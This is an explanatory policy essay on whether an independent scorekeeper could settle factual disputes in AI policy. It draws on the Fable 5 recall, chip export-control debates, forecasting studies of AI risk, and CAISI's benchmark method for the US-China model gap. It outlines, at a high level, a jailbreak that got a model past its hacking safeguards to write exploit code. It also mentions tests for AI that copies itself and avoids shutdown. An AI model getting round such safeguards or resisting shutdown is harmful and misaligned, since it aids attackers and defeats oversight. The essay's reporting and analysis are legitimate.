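# Could an independent scorekeeper settle factual disputes in AI policy?

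## What a scorekeeper is and why AI policy might want one

In public policy, a scorekeeper is a standing body that publishes findings of fact for people who disagree about policy, but does not decide the policy itself. The usual American example is the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what bills before the US Congress would cost. Several people have proposed something similar for artificial intelligence because arguments about AI policy often stall on factual questions, such as how many advanced chips China has, how far its models trail American ones, and what a new model can do. In June 2026 the US government and the AI company Anthropic clashed over a question of this kind.

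### The Fable 5 dispute

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic, a leading American AI developer, released Claude Fable 5. It was the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which is so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic let only a small group of trusted organisations use it. Fable 5 was the version for everyone else, with safeguards that block requests for help with hacking. Three days after the release, Anthropic switched off both models for every customer.

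Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting the model that gets round its safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it on June 11, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). At least five other companies also called senior officials, according to Axios's *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The next afternoon, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down. That evening, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter requiring a government licence before any foreign national, anywhere, could use either one. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone.

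Lutnick's stated reason was an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, added that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Sacks thought a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon was serious, as Tom's Hardware reported in *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) also reported a suspicion that a China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said nobody had raised this in the talks about the jailbreak.

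Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. It said the technique had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. The two sides also disagreed about the history. Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved the release, while officials complained to Axios, in *They screwed us* (2026), that the company had failed to honour a recent executive order on cybersecurity.

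Outsiders could check very little of this. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* reported that the National Security Agency had reviewed Amazon's findings and concluded that users could remove the guardrails, but the public learned of that through the press. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read Amazon's report because Anthropic shared it, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with the report's contents. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) said the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government's finding of risk some basis in the public record, but that a worldwide licence requirement on those grounds had no precedent.

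On June 18 four House members, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask for the technical evaluations behind the decision (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked whether other public models had the same capability and whether the department had tested all of them against one standard.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, 18 days after imposing them. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also refused more harmless coding requests. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, and Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every other model it tried could do the same, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5. It added that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI),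 the Commerce Department's unit for testing AI models, agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". A company's account of a government finding is weaker evidence than the finding itself would be.

The dispute ended in a bargain. Anthropic made commitments to the government, and Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls. The law firm Spencer Fane noted in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that the specific terms of Anthropic's commitments remain undisclosed. Lutnick justified lifting the controls by citing the risks "now presented" by the models, in a statement that Fox Business quoted in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. That wording would fit whether Anthropic had closed a dangerous hole or there had never been one.

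### What a scorekeeper does

While the models were still offline, Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, wrote in *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (Washington Examiner, 2026) that the country had "no neutral way to settle it". A scorekeeper might have settled part of the dispute. It could have run Amazon's technique on Fable 5 and a dozen other models and published what each produced. Officials would still have had to decide whether the results justified recalling a commercial product.

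A regulator also decides what people may do and can punish those who disobey. In the Fable case the regulator was the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that assessing models was CAISI's function, according to S&P Global (2026). CAISI's work is therefore closer to scorekeeping, though both offices answer to the commerce secretary.

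A verifier checks whether one product or company meets a set standard. An example is the independent verification organization (IVO), a private tester that a bipartisan House bill would license to examine the most powerful models. Hadfield, who helped develop the idea and supports the bill, compares the work to a crash test. A scorekeeper, by contrast, covers many products, companies or countries at once and sets no pass mark.

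An advisory panel recommends policy, as the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology does. Sacks co-chairs it, which shows how closely such a panel can be tied to one side of a dispute. A fact-checker such as PolitiFact rates statements after politicians make them, whereas a scorekeeper publishes its figures whether or not anyone has misstated them. An arbitrator hears two parties and gives a ruling that binds them but settles nothing for anyone else. In Major League Baseball, for instance, a panel picks either the salary a player asks for or the one the club offers.

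### What it would mean to settle a dispute

People can mean three quite different things when they say that a finding settled an argument.

Settling a dispute by belief means both sides come to believe the finding. If Sacks and Amodei had both accepted that the jailbreak unlocked nothing beyond what rival models already offered, they would have had much less to argue about.

Settling by shared use means that both sides argue from the same number while still disputing what it implies. The Fable dispute produced a candidate for such a number. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it opens up, how little effort an attack then needs, and how easily somebody could come across the technique. An official and a company could agree on all four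 scores and still disagree about a recall. (A scale that the scored companies write themselves has an obvious problem with neutrality, of course.)

Settling a dispute by rule means that a law or procedure makes a finding binding, whether or not people believe it. For example, a statute could block a release until the developer fixes any jailbreak above a certain severity. The June order had legal force without any finding that outsiders could inspect.

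### What the arguments are about

Beyond the abilities of single models, most of the factual quarrels in AI policy involve a handful of technical terms.

AI chips are processors that do a huge number of simple calculations at once. Developers need thousands of them to train a model and more to run it for users. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the best ones, and TSMC in Taiwan makes them.

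**Training compute** is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second for 100 days without a pause, would perform about 9 × 10^25 FLOP. A count of chips therefore gives a rough ceiling on compute. Compute is in turn a rough guide to capability, which tends to rise with compute but also depends on the data and the model's design. Companies used to publish such details more freely, and Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* urges them to do so again.

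**Benchmarks.** A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers usually run benchmarks on their own models and announce the results. For example, Anthropic said when it launched Fable 5 that the model was state of the art on nearly all the benchmarks the company had tried. The think tank IFP has pointed out that when a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek startled Washington in early 2025, the first American reaction relied on DeepSeek's own analysis of the model's abilities. Scores also mislead when a model has seen the questions in training, so some testers use a held-out benchmark, whose questions they keep private.

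A model's weights are the numbers set during its training. Anyone can download an **open-weight model**, run it and test it without asking permission. Fable 5 is closed. Customers reach it only through servers that Anthropic or its partners control, so the company could withdraw it in an evening. Outsiders can still test a closed model as customers, but only with its safeguards on.

**Export controls** are rules that require a company to get a licence before it sends certain goods or technology abroad. American law also counts giving technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, so the June order applied to Anthropic's own staff. Washington has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but not consistently. FDD, a think tank that wants tighter rules, says the Commerce Department barred some sales to the subsidiaries of Chinese buyers while authorising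 exports of higher-end chips in return for a share of the revenue (FDD, 2026).

### Who the two sides are

"Both sides" can refer to at least four pairs of opponents, and a source that would satisfy one pair might mean nothing to another.

Republicans and Democrats are the most familiar opposing sides. Hadfield describes the right as distrusting government and the left as distrusting markets. That makes it hard to decide who should run and fund a scorekeeper, since either government or private funding could lead one side to distrust it.

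AI companies and the government are a second pair of disputants, and the Fable case shows how partisanship can affect their disagreements. Axios reported that after the shutdown, Anthropic enlisted an outside cybersecurity expert, whom the administration regarded as a "radical Democrat".

The United States and China are a third case. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts the best Chinese models several months or more behind the American frontier. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites Chinese experts who think Americans are anxious as China closes the gap. Both could be right, because a gap of several months can be shrinking. But neither government is likely to let the other's institutions measure it.

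The remaining pair is the supporters and opponents of chip export controls. In August 2025 Yuichiro Kakutani of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, called on Congress to require an annual government report on Chinese technology, to give both sides an agreed set of facts. Kakutani (2025), in *America Needs a "China Tech Power Report"*, complained that participants in the debate sometimes seem to be "operating on completely different sets of facts". Critics point to DeepSeek as proof that the controls failed, while supporters say the controls have stalled China in critical sectors. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the Chinese military does not use the company's chips, but researchers have found them in Chinese military contracts.

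Estimates of smuggling differ just as widely. Some former officials put the number of banned Nvidia chips that reached China at 25,000. Think tanks give a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000. Kakutani also cites an estimate by Lennart Heim, then at the research organisation RAND, that nearly 3 million chips made by TSMC in breach of the controls probably went to the Chinese company Huawei. Heim's estimate covers chips that TSMC manufactured, however, not smuggled Nvidia chips. Part of the confusion is about what to count, and an official report could clear that up quite easily. It would be harder to convince critics that Commerce, which runs the controls and would help to write the report, had judged them fairly.

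### The argument for a scorekeeper

The case for an AI scorekeeper rests on five premises:

1. Disputes about AI policy turn partly on facts.
2. It is possible to measure those facts.
3. Opposing sides can come to trust one source.
4. Such a source can survive political pressure.
5. Somebody can build one for AI, with the access it needs.

How strongly each premise must hold depends on the kind of settlement. Settling by belief requires all five. Settling by shared use can work with less trust, since each side only has to find the number harder to dismiss than to use. Settling by rule can work even on people who reject the finding altogether, but then more depends on each number, and whoever produces it faces more pressure.

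The Fable dispute partly supports the premise about facts. Anthropic and the administration disagreed about the factual question of what Amazon's technique unlocked, but they also disagreed about whether a narrow jailbreak is reason enough to recall a product, which is a judgement. The relevant facts vary in how easily they can be measured. Anyone with access can run one prompt through eight models and compare the answers, but no such test gives the odds that a foreign intelligence service will obtain Mythos, the risk Lutnick cited.

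Trust looks harder to win. *US, China Psy-Op Accusations Signal Deep Distrust on AI Regulation* (Siegel, 2026) describes prominent Americans dismissing both the campaign to slow AI development and the opposition to data centres as "psy-ops" that serve China. People who believe this about their opponents may well believe it about any scorekeeper whose numbers help those opponents. As for surviving political pressure, the Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026) calls bodies inside government politically fragile, citing the US AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration turned into CAISI.

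AI companies largely control who can test their models. Before the launch of Fable 5, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards in cooperation with Anthropic. Independent testing groups, in Hadfield's words, "survive on whatever access they can negotiate". The Technology Policy Institute has proposed a body that would not need access to proprietary models. Its staff of about fourteen scholars, with a budget of $12 million a year, would study the incentives and institutions around AI. Such a body could have written a useful history of the Fable dispute, but it could not have determined what the model could do.

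## How much of the disagreement is about facts

Disputes about AI policy are partly about facts, as the case for an AI scorekeeper assumes, but much of what people argue about has no answer yet that anyone could publish.

### Five kinds of question

Some questions concern present facts that anyone can check, such as whether an open-weight model passes a given test. Others concern hidden facts, such as the number of advanced chips in Chinese data centres. These questions have a true answer today, but outsiders can only estimate it because somebody is keeping it secret or nobody has counted. Causal claims are about what produced a result, and therefore what would have happened without it. Forecasts are about what will happen, and value judgements are about what is worth having and what is worth giving up for it.

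A scorekeeper is most reliable on present and hidden facts. Scorekeepers also publish forecasts, such as the Congressional Budget Office's cost estimates, but nobody can check a forecast on the day it comes out.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) tried to measure how much of the AI debate is of each kind. They took transcripts of 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, an interview show that has hosted many AI researchers, and used several language models to break each guest's argument into premises and label them. Then they paired optimists with pessimists and looked for contradictions between their arguments. They counted a contradiction as a "root" if it would remain even if all the others were settled.

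Of the root disagreements over whether AI threatens human survival, 19% were about current facts, 40% about causal claims, 26% about forecasts and 11% about values. Of those over jobs, 7.5% were about current facts and nearly half were about forecasts. Facts made up about 41% of all the premises in the podcast, but the guests seldom disputed the facts that others cited.

Even the 19% probably overstates how much a scorekeeper could settle. One pair in the study was Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who thinks its dangers are manageable, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control a superintelligent system permanently. They agree on the current state of the technology. The only root disagreement between them that the study labelled "factual" is whether the historical pattern of countermeasures catching up with new technologies applies to risks that allow no second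 chance, which no statistics office could look up. The factual share is probably higher in Washington's disputes over chips, which involve a lot more counting than the long-run questions podcast guests like to discuss.

### Do export controls work?

People often ask whether American controls on chip exports to China work as if that were a single question. It contains all five kinds.

| Kind of question | Example from the chip debate | What could answer it |
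|---|---|---|
| Present fact | Which chips may a Chinese company legally buy today? | Reading the rules |
| Hidden fact | How many banned chips have reached China anyway? | Inspections and company records, with a margin of error |
| Causal claim | Would Chinese models be better by now without the controls? | Comparison with a history that did not happen |
| Forecast | Will China soon make enough advanced chips of its own? | Waiting |
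| Value judgement | Is a slower Chinese AI industry worth the cost to American firms and to cooperation on safety? | Argument, bargaining and votes |

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues for the controls, which restrict Chinese companies that Anthropic competes with. The Cairo Review's essay *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025) argues against them. Both say that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek have built strong models despite the controls, but they explain this differently. Anthropic credits the developers' talent, their use of loopholes in the rules, and "distillation", which means training a model on the outputs of a rival's model. The essay cites DeepSeek, and Huawei's effort to rebuild the chip supply chain inside China, as evidence that Washington can do little to slow Chinese firms.

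This dispute depends partly on facts that aren't public. Anthropic's explanation depends on the loopholes and the distillation being large, so it would be seriously weakened if inspectors found few banned chips and little copying. If they found a lot of both, the critics could no longer claim that Chinese firms overcame the shortage through innovation alone, but they could still argue that any such controls are bound to leak.

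The other layers of the disagreement would remain. Critics worry that the controls push China to build its own chip industry faster. Anthropic answers that Beijing's big industrial programmes began years before the controls did, which is true but does not show how hard China would have tried without them. Anthropic also forecasts that closing the loopholes now could lock in an American lead of 12 to 24 months. It cites an analysis of company roadmaps in which Huawei produces 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. On safety, the two sides make opposite causal claims. Anthropic thinks China is most likely to engage on AI safety when America is far ahead, while the essay says that American policy has blocked an international safety regime and raised the risk of a conflict over Taiwan.

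The two sides also mean different things by "work," because they want different things. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, traces this difference. Officials under President Biden came to believe that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most mental work, was close, and that the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage. On that view, every advanced chip sold to China is a loss. Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser in the Trump White House, has called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction, and Sacks has said that winning means the world runs on American technology. By Sacks's definition, the same sale may count as a gain. The two camps could therefore agree on exactly how many chips were sold and still disagree about whether the sales were good for the United States.

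### An oracle for the present

Suppose an oracle would truthfully answer any question about the world today, including secrets, but no questions about the future, what would have happened otherwise, or what anyone ought to do. It would be a better scorekeeper than any real institution could be, so a real scorekeeper couldn't settle any dispute that the oracle left unsettled.

The oracle would settle several disputes immediately. It could give the number of smuggled chips, DeepSeek's computing power, and the Chinese military's stock of Nvidia hardware. In the Fable dispute, it could say whether a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. It could also reveal what the leaders in Beijing intend. Many in Washington assume that China is racing towards AGI, while Transformer points out that AI+, the country's most comprehensive AI plan, does not mention AGI. China's intentions are facts about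 the present, and much American policy rests on a guess about them, but no scorekeeper will ever have the access needed to publish them.

The oracle would not settle whether Chinese models would be further ahead without the controls, because it does not answer counterfactual questions. It would also leave open whether AGI is near, on which much of the case for the controls depends. Some answers would give both sides new arguments. If the oracle reported a very large number of smuggled chips, supporters of the controls would ask for more inspectors and critics would say the policy had failed.

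### Young workers and the job figures

Governments already come fairly close to being the scorekeeper on some subjects, such as employment. Statistics offices have counted jobs for decades, yet people still disagree about whether AI is taking work from young people.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews the early studies. In 2025 Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. Humlum and Vestergaard found similar declines in Denmark, but these were not strongly linked to employers' adoption of generative AI. Davis (2026) found that employment in highly exposed American sectors had lagged since late 2022, but wages there had not fallen.

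Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen also found that wages in the exposed occupations rose as employment fell, which would fit employers keeping fewer but more experienced workers. But Gimbel and colleagues (2025) found that the overall mix of occupations, sorted by exposure to AI, had stayed broadly stable.

These researchers disagree mostly about how many young people would have had jobs if generative AI had never appeared, which a head count of those who have jobs cannot show. The Danish study comes closest to a test, because it compares employers that adopted the technology with employers that did not. Better records of which firms use AI would therefore help more than another monthly employment figure. A scorekeeper could collect those records, which would reduce the disagreement about AI's effect on jobs but not settle it.

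Economists' forecasts show the same pattern. Karger and colleagues asked economists to predict growth in general and again on the assumption that AI advances slowly, moderately or rapidly by 2030. That let them separate two sources of disagreement. Differences over how fast AI would improve accounted for 0.3% of the spread in forecasts of growth in 2030. Differences over what AI of a given ability would do to the economy accounted for 16.1%, and nearly all the rest came from each economist's own uncertainty. Telling every economist today how good AI will be in 2030 would remove very little of the disagreement between them. (Tom Cunningham, an economist whom they cite, had concluded in 2025 that the disagreement is mainly about the AI.)

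The forecasts also did not explain what policies people wanted. The economists expected a federal job guarantee to raise the share of people in the labour force more than any of the five other policies in the survey, but only 13.7% of them supported it, compared with 57.1% of the general public.

### Two camps and eight weeks of argument

Perhaps people who disagree about AI have never worked out which facts would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and test predictions, had people who disagreed try this in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

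The organisers recruited 22 people. The 11 sceptics had all put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1% in an earlier tournament. Nine were "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and two were experts in the field. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other specialists whom the organisers expected to give a figure above 10%. The organisers found these participants partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. Over eight weeks the two groups read background material, argued online and in moderated video calls, and looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would shift their views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31.

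At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse with no recovery. The median concerned participant gave 25%. At the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Little of even this small change came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because of how governments and the public had begun to respond to AI.

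The participants and organisers came up with about 250 candidate questions. One of the best was whether METR (then called ARC Evals), which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A scorekeeper might publish a finding like this. For the typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would be expected to shrink a gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

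A finding can narrow a disagreement whichever way it turns out if the two sides expected different results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a worried person puts the risk at 20% and a sceptic puts it at 1%, a gap of 19 points. The worried person thinks there is an 80% chance that testers will find the dangerous ability, and would move to 24% if they find it and 4% if they don't. The sceptic thinks there is a 10% chance, and would move to 5.5% or 0.5%. The gap would fall to 18.5 points if the testers found the ability and to 3.5 if they did not. If both people had given the finding the same odds, the gap could not have shrunk on average, because widening after one result would cancel any narrowing after the other.

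The facts most worth measuring are those on which the opposing sides would predict different answers. Much of what people argue about doesn't meet that standard. The sceptics and the concerned group gave almost the same odds (90% and 88%) that AI better than humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work would arrive by 2100, so its arrival would do little to reconcile them. They did disagree about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with median dates of 2450 and 2045, but no test due by 2030 could show which group was right. Rosenberg and colleagues also found questions whose answers would be expected to push the groups further apart.

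This was a hard case for settling disagreement with facts, because the organisers picked people for their strong disagreement and asked them about an event that has never happened. Still, the METR question did well because the sceptics, who had not been impressed by theoretical arguments, said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would shift their views, while the concerned group would be reassured by years of testing that found nothing.

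The study took place when GPT-4 was new, and the Forecasting Research Institute has continued its research since. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, its report on the 2022 tournament from which the sceptics came, compared forecasts with outcomes on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate, so the results gave neither group a reason to dismiss the other.

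A newer panel shows more agreement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale that puts credit cards at 7, electricity at 8 and the rise of humans at 10. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026 the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between them. The two groups also gave similar median forecasts, 3.4 and 3.5 hours, for the length of software task that an AI will be able to complete 80% of the time at the end of 2026. METR had measured a model at just over three hours before the survey closed. But an impact of 10 could be wonderful or terrible, so agreement on the size of AI's impact does not show agreement on the question that so divided the 2023 groups.

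### Saying and believing

Some disagreement about facts may express loyalty to a side rather than sincere belief. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) offered survey respondents small payments for answering partisan factual questions correctly, and also for admitting that they did not know. The payments sharply reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers. The researchers concluded that the gulf in beliefs "may be more illusory than real", and that people often recognise how little they know.

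Later work suggests a smaller effect. Matthew Graham reanalysed 44 such studies covering 242 survey questions and found that cheerleading accounted for about a quarter of the measured partisan bias (PoliSciData, *Partisan 'Cheerleading' Accounts For About a Quarter of Survey Bias*). Partisan gaps also persisted when Peterson and Iyengar paid respondents for accuracy and let them look things up first (*Partisan Gaps in Political Information and Information-Seeking Behavior*, 2021). The effect can still be large on particular subjects. Paying for accuracy around the 2024 election cut the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' inflation expectations by about 70% (Rholes and Wabitsch, *When Talk Isn't Cheap*, 2026).

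If that carries over to AI, a scorekeeper might change the minds of people who sincerely believe a wrong number. People who half know the number is wrong would learn nothing from a correction, but they may find the claim more awkward to repeat once an official figure is easy to look up. In their case, the scorekeeper would be settling the dispute by shared use. The experiments are only a rough guide to Washington, however, because Bullock's respondents were paid for correct answers or for admitting they didn't know, while lobbyists and press secretaries are paid to sound certain.

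### What narrowing is worth

Supporters of a scorekeeper can accept nearly all of this and reply that narrowing a dispute is useful even when nobody can end it. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), which urges the largest AI research conference to take on that work, argues that people who disagree fundamentally can still agree on better measurement and on procedures for reducing uncertainty. It gives the example of releasing models openly. Experts disagree about how risky this is, but they broadly agree on measuring "marginal" risk, the danger a model adds to what people could already do without it. Anthropic's draft severity scale for jailbreaks is based on much the same idea.

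Scholars who have worked with their opponents report something similar. In a survey described in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said that somebody's beliefs had shifted and 24% said that nobody's had. The other 41% or so gave complicated answers, often that each side now knew better when its own theory held.

The people most worth informing may be those outside the dispute. Koçak and colleagues think that mapping a debate helps observers and policymakers even if it never changes the minds of the people having it. The four House members who wrote to Lutnick about Fable 5 asked for test results, and their request didn't depend on Sacks and Amodei reconciling.

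Opponents can also agree on what to do even when their estimates differ widely. One sceptic in the 2023 project thought that a 1% chance of AI killing most of humanity and a 25% chance called for the same policy response, because both were "too damn high". Facts matter most to people whose decision depends on a threshold, such as an official who would recall a model only if a jailbreak gives attackers something they could not get elsewhere.

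## How far Chinese models trail American ones

When DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026, estimates of how far it trailed American models ranged from about two months to eight. This capability gap is how many months earlier the leading country had a model as good as the trailing country's best. A scorekeeper needs facts that somebody can measure, and the gap should be one of the easier ones, because nearly all of China's leading models are open-weight and outsiders can test them freely.

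### Two months or eight

The eight-month figure came from CAISI, the Commerce Department unit that later commented on Fable 5's safeguards. CAISI tested V4 Pro itself and found that it performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, then eight months old. It also looked at the benchmark results in DeepSeek's own technical report, where V4 Pro seemed level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out only about two months earlier.

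Other testers' estimates fell in between. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, combines many public benchmarks into one index. It found that from January to late May 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. Its separate comparison of Chinese and American models, which covered releases up to the end of 2025, found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested only hacking. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that V4 Pro matched a model five months older on short tasks.

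People also disagree about the trend. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* pointed out that CAISI's chart shows the American lead growing, while the index kept by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, shows a fairly steady gap. It added that CAISI probably has a political agenda.

### How CAISI turns test scores into one number

CAISI borrowed its method from item response theory, which psychologists developed to score exams. The theory separates how able each student is from how hard each question is. CAISI treats models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. Its V4 Pro comparison used results from 35 models and 16 benchmarks.

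Each model gets one ability number, θ, and each task gets one difficulty number, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has a 50% chance of success when its ability equals the difficulty, a 73% chance when its ability is one unit higher, and a 27% chance when it is one unit lower. A computer then looks for the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce the record of successes and failures.

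A model's odds of succeeding at a task, meaning its chance of success divided by its chance of failure, are e^(θ − δ), where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. If two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their abilities. CAISI converts abilities to a scale like chess Elo ratings, on which every extra 200 points multiplies the odds by about three.

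V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1260. The difference of 460 points is 2.3 steps of 200, and 3^2.3 is about 12, so GPT-5.5 has odds about 12 times as good on any given task. (CAISI later described the same scale as a tenfold change for every 400 points, which makes the ratio about 14. The threefold figure is a rounding.)

With a 12 to 1 odds ratio, the gap in success rates depends on how hard the task is. If V4 Pro succeeds 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 57% of the time. If V4 Pro succeeds half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 92% of the time. If V4 Pro succeeds 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 99% of the time, so the two models would seem almost equal if tested only on tasks that easy.

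CAISI converts the gap from points to months by plotting each model's score against its release date and finding when American models reached V4 Pro's level. The calculation reduces each model's ability to one number, so it assumes that a model that is better at one kind of task is better at all of them, which doesn't fit V4 Pro very well.

### Three tests decide the answer

CAISI ran V4 Pro on nine current benchmarks in five domains. These are the percentages for V4 Pro, GPT-5.5, and Opus 4.6, one of the models V4 Pro matched in DeepSeek's results.

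| Benchmark | Domain and content | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber: hard hacking puzzles | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software: fixing reported bugs | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| PortBench (private) | Software: rewriting a program in another language | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| FrontierScience | Science: olympiad and PhD-level problems | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science: graduate-level multiple choice | 96 | 91 | 90 |
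| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics contest | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics contest | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics contest | 99 | 94 | 96 |

On six of the nine benchmarks, V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 are practically tied, with simple averages of 87.8% and 87.2%. Someone who saw only those six would agree with DeepSeek. On the other three (the hacking puzzles, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2), which DeepSeek's report did not feature, V4 Pro averages 41% and Opus 4.6 averages 56%.

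The measured gap also depends on how CAISI weights the tests. It counts each of the five domains equally, and each benchmark equally within its domain. ARC-AGI-2 is the only one of these nine tests in its domain, so it carries a fifth of the total weight, as much as the three mathematics contests together. V4 Pro does badly on three of the nine tests, and those three carry half the weight.

Simple averages are much cruder than CAISI's fitted scores, but they show roughly how much the gap depends on the choice and weighting of tests. V4 Pro trails Opus 4.6 by 7.7 percentage points with CAISI's weights and by 4.8 when all nine tests count equally. Dropping the two tests whose questions are not public cuts the gap to 1.4 points, and dropping the hacking puzzles as well puts V4 Pro ahead by 0.7.

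CAISI's weighting is easy to defend. Without it, three very similar mathematics contests would outweigh everything else, even though all three models score at least 92% on them and so hardly differ. But a mathematician and a security agency could reasonably want different weights.

### Were DeepSeek's own scores wrong?

DeepSeek probably did not overstate its score on GPQA-Diamond, at least not by much. CAISI reproduced the score, mainly to make sure that it had set the model up properly.

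Epoch AI had made the same kind of check more widely. It took the best model it had tested from each of eight developers, all released between 2023 and 2025, and compared each model's published GPQA-Diamond score with its own result. None of the eight differences was statistically significant, and the largest was 2.8 points, for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. DeepSeek's R1 had a published score of 71.5%, and Epoch measured 71.7%. The comparison covers only one multiple-choice test, and developers have more freedom in how they run tests where the model works as an agent, using tools over many steps.

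For example, Z.ai, another Chinese developer, reports in *GLM-5.3* (2026) that it ran its model through three rounds of ExploitBench, a test of writing code that exploits software flaws, and credited it with every capability it reached in any round. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model reached 4, 4 and 5 of the 16 possible capabilities in the three rounds, and 7 different ones in total. Pooling the rounds would give a score of 44%, while averaging them would give 27%. Either score is honest if the developer says which one it is reporting.

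Most of the disagreement over V4 Pro comes from DeepSeek's choice of tests, so a scorekeeper that only caught developers publishing false numbers would have found little to correct.

### Worn-out tests and private ones

DeepSeek could look good on public benchmarks without cheating, because the questions spread online and into training data, and developers tune their models on tests that customers watch.

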